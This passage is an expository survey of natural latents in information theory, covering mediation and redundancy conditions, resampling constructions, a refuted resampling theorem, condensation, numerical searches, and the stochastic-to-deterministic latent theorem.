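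Suppose that, given the overall content of an image, a row of 1,000 pixels is Gaussian and forms a chain in which neighbours correlate 0.9. Each neighbouring pair then shares 1.2 bits, so the residual dependence of the row is 999 × 1.2 ≈ 1,200 bits. An autoencoder can lower its loss far more by storing this texture than by storing a few bits about what the picture shows. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) similarly argues that when the decoder treats pixels separately, Λ has to capture all the correlations between them, including local detail. A small latent can do this for simple images such as handwritten digits, but not for more complex photographs.

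One remedy is a decoder that models the dependence between pixels. *Structured Uncertainty in the Observation Space of Variational Autoencoders* (2022) gives the decoder's noise a simplified covariance matrix, though training was unstable without a constraint on the variance. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* uses a decoder that predicts pixels from other pixels, which leaves more of Λ free for global features. But D + R then no longer bounds the pixels' residual dependence, because the decoder can model that dependence itself.

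Single units can be good observables in other data. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* points out that a separate decoder makes the same assumption as mean-field theory in physics, where each particle responds only to a common field.

Words in a text are a harder case. Masked diffusion language models fill in several missing tokens (words or word fragments) at once, drawing each one separately. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the error of such a step is the tokens' total correlation given the context, plus a KL term for each token's prediction. D contains the same two kinds of error. In *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026) estimated this total correlation in four such models and, in a subset of cases, compared their estimates with the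 exact error from drawing the tokens separately. The estimates ranked sets of tokens in much the same order as the exact error, but on prose they were typically 0.4 to 1.1 bits too low. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adds a latent for the whole text to remove the dependence. In its worked example, this removes all the residual correlation, but only because the example makes the tokens independent given the latent and the context.

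For images, another option is to use patches as observables. If we divide the row of 1,000 pixels into ten patches of 100, only the pixels at the nine boundaries link one patch to the next, and the residual dependence falls from about 1,200 bits to 10.8. If we also leave out pixels between patches so that their nearest edges are 20 steps apart, it falls to 0.1 bits. Nearly all of the texture is now inside single patches, where TC(X|Λ) doesn't measure it. The decoder then has to model the pixels within each patch jointly and treat only the patches separately.

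Larger patches also hide structure, because an object that fits inside one patch creates no dependence between patches, so Λ does not need to record it. If a single patch covers the whole image, there is no dependence between patches to explain. In two dimensions, neighbouring patches meet along a whole edge, so larger patches share more texture with each neighbour unless there is a gap between them. The size and spacing of the patches therefore help determine which features of an image a latent has to explain.

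## Natural latents and the resampling construction

Even with the observables fixed, many different latents can give low residual dependence. For two of the sensors, conditioning on a copy of either report makes the reports independent. Suppose one person's model uses a copy of the first report as its latent and another's uses a copy of the second. The two models make identical predictions, but neither person can work out the other's latent from their own, because the reports disagree 18% of the time.

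Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have nearly identified the candidate meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions that guarantee one model's latent is a function of any other's. They call a latent a mediator if it leaves no residual dependence among the observables. They also require redundancy, which means that each observable alone reveals the latent.

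### Why a mediator determines every recoverable variable

Let Λ be a mediator for X1 and X2, and let Λ′ be a variable that can be computed exactly from either observable, so Λ′ = f(X1) = g(X2). The central theorem is that Λ determines Λ′.

This holds because X1 and X2 are independent given any value of Λ, so f(X1) and g(X2) are too. But f(X1) and g(X2) are always equal, and two independent variables must both be constant if they are always equal. Λ′ therefore has a single value for each value of Λ. In the toy case where X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C), the shared bit A can be recovered from either observable, so every mediator must determine A, whatever else it contains.

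The theorem also has an approximate form:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives this result in a few lines. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the sum of the part that learning X1 would resolve and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(Λ′|X1). The resolved part is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X2), because X1 provides I(X1;X2|Λ) bits about X2 once Λ is known, and X2 determines Λ′ up to H(Λ′|X2) bits. The derivation works almost unchanged if Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, replaces entropy. It then applies to individual objects and needs no probabilities.

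The bound can be loose. With the three sensors, the coin is a mediator, and the majority vote has a redundancy error of 0.436 bits given any one report. The theorem implies that at most 0.87 bits of uncertainty about the vote remain given the coin, but the actual amount is 0.18 bits.

A natural latent is both a mediator and recoverable. Every mediator determines it because it is recoverable, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest recoverable variable, since any mediator determines every recoverable variable. Two exact natural latents therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values. If all the errors are at most ε, each latent has at most 3ε bits of uncertainty given the other.

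Wentworth and Lorell also expect many kinds of minds to settle on natural latents. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest mediator, and one that must not rely on any single input benefits from information that every input contains. These arguments are informal, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular learning process finds natural latents.

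### Translating between two models

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on P(X1, X2), and each uses their own mediator to explain the dependence between X1 and X2. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. A natural latent guarantees this because every mediator determines it.

A natural latent is the only kind of mediator guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob might choose. Bob might choose X1 itself, or X2, because both are mediators. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition. Other methods try to exclude such copies of the observables as trivial, but they are the worst cases Alice has to allow for.

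The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is a copy of X1, it determines Alice's, but hers doesn't determine his unless his is natural too. The theorem also doesn't provide the translation or show that it is easy to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two speakers would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They suggest that scientists could use the same condition to ensure that a concept carries over to a new theory, provided the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new one explains all the dependence between them.

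Assuming that two agents agree on the distribution of the observables is a strong assumption. Suppose Alice believes that X1 and X2 are independent strings of 1,000 fair bits. Bob believes that they are identical, except for a one-in-a-million chance that they are independent. The KL divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's is at most 20 bits. Yet Alice's natural latent is a constant, while Bob's is the whole string, which has a redundancy error of 0.001 bits.

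### The median of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. All biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. The two batches of flips are the observables, and they are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often.

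The first batch determines this median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median but can have a different one if the bias is near one half, so it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Wentworth and Lorell count this error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch has no error, the inequality above gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

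Neither the median nor the exact bias is a good natural latent. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median leaves 2.9 bits unexplained. The exact bias explains all of it, but its deterministic redundancy error is infinite because it is continuous. Rounding the bias to a few values makes it easier to recover but leaves more dependence between the batches.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if the Gács–Körner measure, the mutual information and Wyner's common information are equal. This happens when X1 and X2 are independent given a part that they share. The rows and columns of their joint probability table can then be sorted into blocks that contain all the probability, with X1 and X2 independent within each block. The block label is the natural latent.

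Noisy measurements rarely meet this condition exactly, so the useful cases are approximate. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. If a random process quickly scrambles most of its state but almost always preserves one part, that part is nearly a natural latent between the early and late states.

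### Strong and weak redundancy

With many observables, redundancy can be defined in two ways. Strong redundancy requires each observable alone to provide nearly all the information about Λ that the whole set provides. Weak redundancy requires only that the remaining observables provide nearly all of it when any one is left out. The bias of a die rolled 1,000 times is weakly but not strongly redundant, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but a single roll gives little information about it.

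Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing the rolls into two groups of 500 and treating each group as one observable. Both groups give similar estimates of the bias, so the bias now approximately satisfies strong redundancy. Grouping also tightens their error bounds, which grow with the number of observables. Two or three groups are enough to prove that two agents' latents match.

Grouping the rolls hides any dependence within a group, as with large image patches, so a pattern that links only the first few rolls would go unnoticed.

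### Redrawing every observable

The examples so far begin with a plausible latent and then check it. A 2024 essay, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, constructs a candidate directly from P(X):

1. For each observable i, draw a new value X′i from the distribution of Xi given the actual values of all the other observables.
2. Make these draws independently of one another, and use the whole set X′ = (X′1, ..., X′n) as the latent.

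In the toy case, redrawing X1 = (A, B) given X2 = (A, C) keeps A, which X2 contains, and replaces B with a fresh random bit. Redrawing X2 likewise keeps A and replaces C. X′ therefore determines A and gives no other information about the observables.

The method adapts an idea from an earlier essay, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, in which one observable at a time is repeatedly redrawn given the others. Suppose X1 is a coin flip and X2 is a written record of it. If the record is always right, every redraw reproduces the original result. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original result by 0.8, so almost nothing remains after 100 redraws. In the long run, only information that the other observables determine exactly can survive. Weakly redundant information fades more slowly when many observables carry it. With n noisy measurements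 of a stick, for example, the average measurement drifts so slowly that it takes about n rounds to lose the original length.

The 2024 method redraws each observable only once, so it also retains approximate information. For the three sensors, if the other two reports are both heads, the redrawn report is heads with probability 0.89. If they differ, that probability is 0.5. The resulting X′ leaves 0.057 bits of residual dependence and has a stochastic redundancy error of 0.357 bits. The true coin leaves no residual dependence and has an error of 0.331 bits, so the construction comes close to the coin even though the coin is not part of its input.

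*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proves two theorems about X′. The first is that strong redundancy alone makes X′ a natural latent. Suppose that someone who has seen Xj learns almost nothing more about the other observables from X′. By construction, X′j has the same joint distribution with the others as Xj does, so it is just as informative about them. X′ includes X′j, so it is at least as informative about the others as Xj. Since Xj and X′ together are barely more informative than Xj alone, someone who knows X′ learns almost nothing more about the others from Xj, which is the mediation condition.

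The second theorem, competitive optimality, compares X′ with every possible latent. If any latent has a mediation error of ε_med and a strong redundancy error of ε_red, then the redundancy error of X′ is at most

9ε_med + 7ε_red.

A large error for X′ therefore rules out any very good natural latent. Other methods can seldom rule one out, because a poor search can miss a latent that exists.

The first step of the proof shows that if a good natural latent exists, any two observables are nearly independent given any third. The proof therefore requires at least three observables. This step also suggests a test that needs no latent, searching a dataset for three variables such that any two are nearly independent given the third.

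### What an error of two bits shows

The essay checks the construction on a hidden number θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and 24 measurements of θ, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. It computes X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone. The table compares the stochastic redundancy errors of X′ and θ, in bits.

| Latent | Mediation error | Strong redundancy error | Weak redundancy error |
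|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 2.139 | 0.030 |
| X′ | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.030 |

X′ is almost exactly as good as θ, which is strong evidence that the construction can find a known latent in a Gaussian system. But this doesn't show that θ is a good natural latent under strong redundancy. All the measurements together carry 3.30 bits about θ, and a single one carries only 1.16, so an observer with one measurement lacks about two thirds of the information. The mediation error and all 24 redundancy errors add up to 51.3 bits for θ, but only 24.6 bits for a constant.

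Grouping reverses this ranking. With two groups of 12 measurements, the redundancy error of θ falls to 0.49 bits per group. The total for θ is then 0.99 bits, compared with 2.31 for the constant. With more measurements, the error per group would approach half a bit rather than zero, because the full set always contains twice as many measurements as either group.

The lower bound is also weaker than the close match suggests. The theorem rules out any latent with 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. For an exact mediator, this excludes redundancy errors below 0.30 bits, but does not rule out errors between 0.30 bits and the 2.13 bits that X′ achieves.

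Wentworth and Lorell no longer regard such constructions as the usual way to find natural latents. When a commenter on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* asked how to find them in the language model Llama, the reply was that people will typically find a candidate inside the network by any available method, then check whether it meets the conditions. Resampling is mainly useful for ruling out better latents, such as when designing a toy environment whose natural latents must be known in advance. How to check the conditions in a large network remains an open question. Statistical tests on samples are easier, but a proof based on the network's mechanism might hold up better in unfamiliar situations.

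### A false theorem about redrawing the latent

A later essay, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, resamples the latent instead of the observables. It starts with a latent Λ that has small stochastic redundancy errors for X1 and X2, and replaces it with Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. Once X2 is known, X1 gives no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. The essay claimed that the other is at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

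Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood tried to improve this factor but found a counterexample. In that example, the new error was more than ten times the larger of the original errors. They later found a family of examples in which this ratio grows without limit.

A simpler case shows what goes wrong. Let X2 be an alarm that is on with a tiny probability β. When it is on, X1 is a fair coin flip, and when it is off, X1 is always 0. Let Λ be a copy of X1. The only redundancy error of Λ is the uncertainty about the flip given the alarm, which averages β bits. Λ′ is then a fresh coin flip whenever the alarm is on. For someone who sees X1 = 0, the event Λ′ = 1 has a probability of only about β/4, but if the alarm is on, its probability is one half. KL divergence charges for the logarithm of this ratio, and the new error comes to about

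β × [¼ log₂(1/β) + 0.36] bits.

At β = 0.001 this is 2.9 times the original error, and at one in a trillion it is 10.3 times, which breaks the claimed bound. (The claim assumed that every outcome has a positive probability, but giving the impossible outcomes a small enough probability barely changes these numbers.)

The faulty proof first made all the errors small by hiding Λ most of the time, then treated small errors as squared distances. That approximation requires each outcome to have nearly the same probability under both distributions, but hiding Λ shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays as extreme as before. The claim does hold if the errors are measured with Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a factor of 5 relative to the sum of the original redundancy and mediation errors. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so extreme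 ratios can't make it arbitrarily large.

The counterexample mainly affected *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, whose proof started by redrawing the latent in this way. After checking the counterexample, its authors estimated a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory was fatally flawed. But the alarm example doesn't contradict the theorem's conclusion, because the original Λ, a copy of X1, is already deterministic. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a different proof of the theorem in August 2026. The theorem about mediators, the translation guarantee, and the 2024 results on redrawn observables never relied on the false claim.

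### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share, so it can't describe information that only some of them share. In the earlier example, U, V and T are independent fair bits, and the observables are X1 = (U, V), X2 = (V, T) and X3 = (T, U). A single mediator must contain all three bits, but each observable contains only two.

Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, uses a separate latent for each set of observables that share something. Each latent has a label listing the observables it contributes to, and the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it. For any set S of observables, the score is the sum of the entropies of the latents that contribute to at least one member of S, where each entropy is conditioned on the latents whose labels strictly contain that latent's own. Together, these latents determine every observable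 in S, so the score is never below the joint entropy H(X_S). A condensation is perfect if the score equals H(X_S) for every set S.

In the three-bit example, V contributes to X1 and X2, T to X2 and X3, and U to X3 and X1. The score is 2 bits for X1 alone and 3 bits for any two or all three observables. These scores equal the joint entropies, so the condensation is perfect. A single latent holding all three bits would score 3 bits for X1 alone, and three latents that each copy one observable would score 4 bits for any pair, each one bit too many.

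The link to natural latents is clearest with one latent Λ that contributes to everything, plus a copy of each observable that contributes only to itself. The score for S is then H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ), with the sum over the members of S, and it exceeds the joint entropy by

TC(X_S|Λ) + H(Λ|X_S).

This excess is the residual dependence within S plus the uncertainty about Λ given S. If Λ is a good natural latent, both terms are small for every S. For the three sensors, the largest excess for any S is 0.469 bits for the coin, 0.731 for the constant and 1.269 for the full copy. The majority vote does slightly better than the coin, at 0.436 bits.

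Conversely, all the latents of a good condensation that contribute to more than one observable together form an approximately natural latent, but only with weak redundancy. In the example, this latent is (U, V, T), which any two observables determine.

Condensation also has a uniqueness theorem. Given two perfect condensations of the same observables, each latent in one, together with the latents above it, determines the corresponding group in the other, and vice versa. For natural latents, this reduces to the result that any two determine each other. The approximate version is more complicated because information can end up in a neighbouring latent.

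*Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey, describes a looser condition under which a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough set of the observables it contributes to. In its example, there are many dice with random biases, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two of them. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal every bias. With enough observations per die and little overlap between the dice, the biases are nearly the only latents that meet the condition. The survey describes this example as artificial and suggests finding ones closer to real data.

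The survey also describes cases where latents may not match one to one. In a picture, one latent might record the position of a tree and another the shape of a branch. These stay separate only if the tree's position can be recovered from points that miss the branch, which is harder for a large limb than for a twig. In a more precise case, one repeatedly cuts a random walk into shorter stretches and uses the positions at the cuts as latents. Two people who cut the walk at different places will have different latents, and each of one person's latents corresponds at best to a few of the other's.

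## Direct search for low mediation and redundancy error

Resampling builds a single candidate from P(X). A direct search starts from any P(Λ|X), calculates how badly it violates the natural latent conditions, and adjusts its probabilities to reduce the violation. For two observables, the usual objective is the sum of the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors:

I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

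For a deterministic natural latent, H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) replace the last two terms. The two sums are the stochastic total and the deterministic total.

### Two bits and four parameters

If the two observables and Λ are all binary, P(Λ|X) has four free parameters, the probability that Λ = 1 for each combination of x1 and x2.

A July 2026 essay, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, derives an identity that simplifies the search. For any latent and any distribution,

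I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(X;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The stochastic total is therefore

2 I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X;Λ) − I(X1;X2).

The last term depends only on the data, so minimizing this total is the same as minimizing residual dependence with a weight of β = ½ on the rate. Searching for a stochastic natural latent is therefore a relaxed version of Wyner's problem, and Huang and El Gamal's bipartite solver can solve it with κ = 2/3.

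Plain gradient descent also works. Let L(x1,x2), L(x1) and L(x2) be the base-2 log-odds that Λ = 1 given both observables, only the first and only the second, and let L₀ be the log-odds given neither. The slope of the stochastic total with respect to the parameter for (x1, x2) is

P(x1,x2) × [3L(x1,x2) − 2L(x1) − 2L(x2) + L₀].

For the two fair bits that disagree 10% of the time, a search can start with a latent that equals 1 with probability 0.8 if both bits are 1, 0.2 if both are 0, and 0.5 if they differ. The slopes of the total error are −0.44 for the (1, 1) parameter, 0.44 for (0, 0), and zero for the other two. Moving each parameter by a tenth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the error, changes 0.8 to 0.844 and 0.2 to 0.156 and reduces the total from 0.394 to 0.354 bits. Further steps converge to 0.957 and 0.043, with a total of 0.268 bits. A search that started with all four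 parameters at 0.5 would stay there, because every slope is zero.

The table compares the result with simpler latents, in bits.

| Latent Λ | Mediation error | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copy of one bit | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0.007 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.342 | 0.596 |
| Result of the search | 0.064 | 0.268 | 0.926 |

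The latent with the lowest stochastic total has the highest deterministic total, because most of its uncertainty is noise that neither observable can predict. The copy and the latent in the third row have almost the same total, but the copy has all its error in one redundancy condition, while the third-row latent splits its error into two errors of 0.235 bits. Minimizing the largest single error instead of the sum would favor the third-row latent.

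### How much worse are deterministic latents?

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who found the resampling counterexample, ran searches of this kind to find out how far the lowest total error of a deterministic latent can exceed that of a stochastic one. They began with two fair bits and varied how often the bits agree. When the bits are weakly related, the constant latent has the lowest total error among both deterministic and stochastic latents. By the slope formula, a stochastic latent does better than the constant once the bits disagree less than 25% of the time.

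In that range, every optimized latent had the same form as the one above. It was a coin flip when the bits differed, and its other two probabilities mirrored each other. This leaves one free parameter, which Mathematica could solve for exactly as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. Alfred and Jeremy showed that any small change to this latent raises the total. They think no other latent does better, but haven't proved it.

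The ratio of the two totals peaks at about 1.82, when the bits disagree 11% of the time. At that point I(X1;X2) and H(X1|X2) are both 0.5 bits, so the constant and the copy each have a total of 0.5 bits, while the best stochastic total is 0.275 bits. Making the bits unfair did not seem to raise the ratio. These searches allowed Λ only two values, so a latent with more values might do better.

For observables with three values each, an outer search varied the distribution while an inner search optimized the latents of both kinds. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few that were higher only because the inner search had returned a poor latent.

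The value 1.79 can't be the true maximum. A table for two bits is also a table for three-valued observables whose third value never occurs, so the maximum is at least 1.82. The outer search must have missed the worst cases, so it is weak evidence about larger tables.

### Why the search gets stuck

Alfred and Jeremy found that local optima quickly became a serious problem as the observables gained values. The deterministic total shows why. It can be written as

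I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) − H(Λ|X) + 2H(Λ|X1) + 2H(Λ|X2).

If Λ is a function of X1 alone and a small step makes it slightly random, H(Λ|X1) rises from zero by at least as much as H(Λ|X), and H(Λ|X1) counts twice in the objective. For a small enough step, this increase outweighs any decrease in the other terms. Every function of X1 alone is therefore a local minimum, and so is every function of X2 alone. When both observables are bits, there are three such minima: the constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2. With three values per observable there are at least 9, and with ten values there are at least 231,949, which is too many for a gradient search to cover by restarting from random points.

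The constant and the copies are available for every distribution, so the best deterministic total is at most

min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

In many of Alfred and Jeremy's searches, the best deterministic total was almost exactly this value, so they hoped to prove that the stochastic total is always at least some fixed fraction of it. The earlier example of two strings that agree only on their first k bits rules this out, because it has a perfect natural latent. For 20-bit strings, a search that tried only the constant and the copies would miss that latent and return an error of 10 bits.

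### The lowest possible errors for Gaussian observables

For two Gaussian observables there is an exact answer to check a search against. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* combines its identity with Sula and Gastpar's formula for the lowest rate at a given residual dependence. If the observables have a positive correlation ρ, and Λ leaves as much dependence as a correlation of r would, the two redundancy errors add up to at least

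log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)].

A symmetric Gaussian latent achieves this with equal errors. A random search over other latents found none that did better. The errors of the best options for ρ = 0.8 are listed below in bits.

| Goal | Mediation error | Redundancy error, each | Stochastic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redundancy error (constant) | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Lowest total | 0.208 | 0.132 | 0.470 |
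| Lowest single error | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.476 |
| No mediation error | 0 | 0.424 | 0.848 |

Insisting on zero mediation error is expensive. Accepting just 0.05 bits of it cuts each redundancy error from 0.424 to 0.258 bits.

The lowest possible value for the largest error rises with the correlation, towards 0.208 bits as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 it drops to zero, because Λ can then copy either observable. But the observables also share more information as ρ rises, so an error of 0.2 bits becomes a small fraction of what they share. Whether such a latent counts as natural depends on whether the errors have to be small in absolute terms or only relative to I(X1;X2).

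For every ρ above ½, the total is lowest at r = ½, so this search leaves 0.208 bits of dependence. For ρ up to ½, it returns the constant latent. *Introduction*, the first essay in the same series, covers observables with many features. The best latent reduces every strong correlation between matching features to one common level and ignores features whose correlation is already below it. With equal weights on the errors, that level is ½. If two cameras' views of a room had correlations of 0.9 for an object's position, 0.7 for its size and 0.4 for its colour, the latent would record something about position and size but nothing about colour.

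### Maximizing shared information at a fixed entropy

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes simplifying the search differently, by maximizing Σ I(Xi;Λ) at a fixed entropy instead of minimizing the two errors.

For redundancy, the replacement is exact. The deterministic errors add up to

Σ H(Λ|Xi) = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ),

so when the entropy is fixed, a larger sum always means less error.

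For mediation, it can fail unless Λ is a function of the data, as the coin and the majority vote showed. The essay concludes that an exact mediator always has the largest possible sum for its entropy, but Wyner's hidden bit is a counterexample. It has 1 bit of entropy and leaves no residual dependence between the two bits that disagree 10% of the time, but its sum is 1.404 bits. A copy of either bit has the same entropy and also leaves no dependence, and its sum is 1.531 bits. Maximizing the sum would select the copy, although Wyner's bit has the lower stochastic total.

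The essay also suggests turning a stochastic natural latent into a deterministic one by picking the function of X with the largest sum among those whose entropy equals the stochastic latent's rate. If that function has the same mutual information with each observable as the original latent, the mediation error stays the same and each deterministic redundancy error is at most twice the largest original error. But a function with that entropy need not exist. For example, Wyner's hidden bit has a rate of 0.873 bits, and none of the 15 ways to group the four outcomes of two bits has an entropy between 0.57 and 0.99 bits.

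The essay also argues that an approximate natural latent exists if and only if the largest variable that each observable determines has nearly the same entropy as the smallest exact mediator. This condition is too strict when both variables must be exact. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, another essay in the Gaussian series, considers a fair bit X1 and a copy X2 that is replaced by a fresh coin flip 1% of the time. Only a constant can be recovered exactly from either bit, while any exact mediator needs at least 0.955 bits, so the difference in entropy is almost as large as it can be. Yet a copy of X1 is an approximate natural latent, with a total error of only 0.045 bits.

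If the search considers only functions of the data, both halves of the proposal hold. The deterministic total for n observables is then

TC(X) + (n + 1) H(Λ) − 2 Σ I(Xi;Λ),

which needs only the entropy of Λ and its mutual information with one observable at a time. Whether a search can afford to ignore all other latents depends on how much better a random latent can be.

### The theorem on stochastic and deterministic latents

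In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with errors at most a small constant factor larger. Four months later they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty.

The proof had three steps:

1. Redraw Λ given X2 alone, which makes one redundancy error exactly zero.
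2. Improve this latent until no error can fall without another rising. Setting the derivatives to zero then shows that if two values of Λ can both occur with the same value of X2, they imply the same distribution for X1.
3. Merge all such values. This makes Λ a function of X2 without raising any of the errors.

The resampling counterexample refuted the first step, which the rest of the proof needed. Wentworth and Lorell had optimized latents numerically without that step, and the results often lacked the structure that the third step requires.

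Lorell published a valid proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the data has a deterministic total at most C = 1771 times the stochastic total of any latent. Another researcher had independently formalized the conjecture before the proof appeared, and confirmed that it also proves that version.

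Others soon reduced C, first to 698 with the AI model Fable and later to 96. No lower value appears to have been published. A Lean proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, so Alfred and Jeremy's 1.82 was not the worst case. Lorell expects the true constant to be between about 2 and 5. Another Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number, and applies to strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

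The theorem's current constant is too large to be useful for most data. A constant latent already has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem gives a better bound only if the stochastic latent's total is less than 1/96 of that. This threshold is about 0.21 bits for two photographs that share 20 bits. For the two bits that disagree 10% of the time, it is about 0.006 bits, which is far below the lowest possible total.

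### Why the theorem adds up the errors

A stronger version of the theorem is false, even for two bits. It would guarantee a function of the data with mediation error no larger than the random latent's and redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger.

Suppose Λ copies X1 with probability t and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is (1 − t) I(X1;X2), and its redundancy errors add up to t H(X1|X2). For bits that disagree 10% of the time and t = 0.01, these are 0.526 and 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, so it narrowly misses the limit of 0.526 set by Λ. Every nonconstant function of the two bits has total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times that of Λ. This ratio grows without bound as t approaches 0.

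Λ gains this advantage by time-sharing, switching at random between two simple latents to reach a compromise that no single function can match. Allowing even slightly more dependence removes the advantage, because the constant then qualifies. Comparing latents by the sum of their errors also removes it, because the total for Λ is an average of the totals for the constant and the copy, so it can't be lower than both.

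### What a search can leave out

The theorem lets a search consider only functions of X if a constant factor in the error doesn't matter. A function of X is a way of grouping the possible outcomes, so there are finitely many. Two bits have 15 groupings and two three-valued observables have 21,147, so a computer can check every one and avoid local optima. Two four-valued observables have about 10.5 billion, and checking every grouping soon becomes impossible for larger systems.

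The proof gives no method for finding the right grouping. Lorell has said a constructive proof would be very welcome. The theorem also doesn't justify restricting the search to functions of a single observable or to the constant and the copies. In the example with two strings, a search could safely ignore random latents, but it would still have to find the grouping by the first k bits.

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in May 2025, concerns a stronger conjecture that would simplify the search further. The conjecture is that any two observables have a maximal recoverable variable, which contains nearly all the information about X in every other approximately recoverable variable. A search could then look for the largest recoverable variable and check afterwards whether it also mediates. The maximal variable is easy to find when the observables determine it exactly.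 If each value of X1 is linked to every value of X2 that can occur with it, Λ records which connected group of values the outcome belongs to.

With noise, the conjecture may be false. A commenter suggested many independent copies of a noisy bit as a possible counterexample. If X1 and X2 are strings of 1,000 bits that disagree in 0.1% of positions, each bit of X1 can be recovered from X2 with an error of 0.011 bits. A variable that contains all 1,000 bits has an error of 11.4 bits, far more than a small multiple of 0.011. The argument also requires that no other variable keeps nearly all the information with much less error, which the commenter considered obvious but did not prove.

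### Small changes in the distribution

The theorem and the searches assume that P(X) is known. Alice and Bob's earlier disagreement about two strings showed how much can depend on this assumption. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from June 2024, gives a more extreme case with strings of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are independent, Bob is almost certain that they are identical, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is again a constant and Bob's is a copy of X1, now with errors of only about a billionth of a bit. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their translation guarantee isn't robust when two agents agree only approximately on the distribution.

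The essay's partial remedy is to build both latents by resampling. Alice's latent is then usually noise, but has a tiny chance of containing the string, and Bob's is the reverse. The two agents would still disagree about which latent values are likely, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about X. The essay proves a general bound of this kind, but the bound grows with the number of observables.

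In this example, an exact search would also solve the problem. Let Λ be the string if X1 and X2 match, and "none" otherwise. This function leaves practically no dependence under either view, and its redundancy errors are about 10,000 times smaller than those of the constant or the copy. Alice and Bob would therefore find the same function if they each minimized the total error, and would disagree only about how often its value is "none".

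But a search on real data uses a sample. If Alice's view is correct, a million samples have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of including a matching pair, so her search would give her no reason to prefer this function to a constant. A commenter on the essay questioned whether robustness is desirable, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide a system into parts.

### Attempts on real data

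Nobody appears to have published a direct search on images, language-model activations or other real data that reports both mediation and redundancy errors. All the numerical results come from small probability tables or Gaussian formulas.

One obstacle is the size of the probability table P(Λ|X), which already has 1,048,576 parameters for 20 yes/no observables and a two-valued latent. For images, a neural network would have to replace the table, and the mediation and redundancy errors would be subject to the same estimation problems that make small dependence hard to measure. Kleinman and colleagues' autoencoder for pairs of rendered scenes comes closest to this approach, but its loss covers only the redundancy error.

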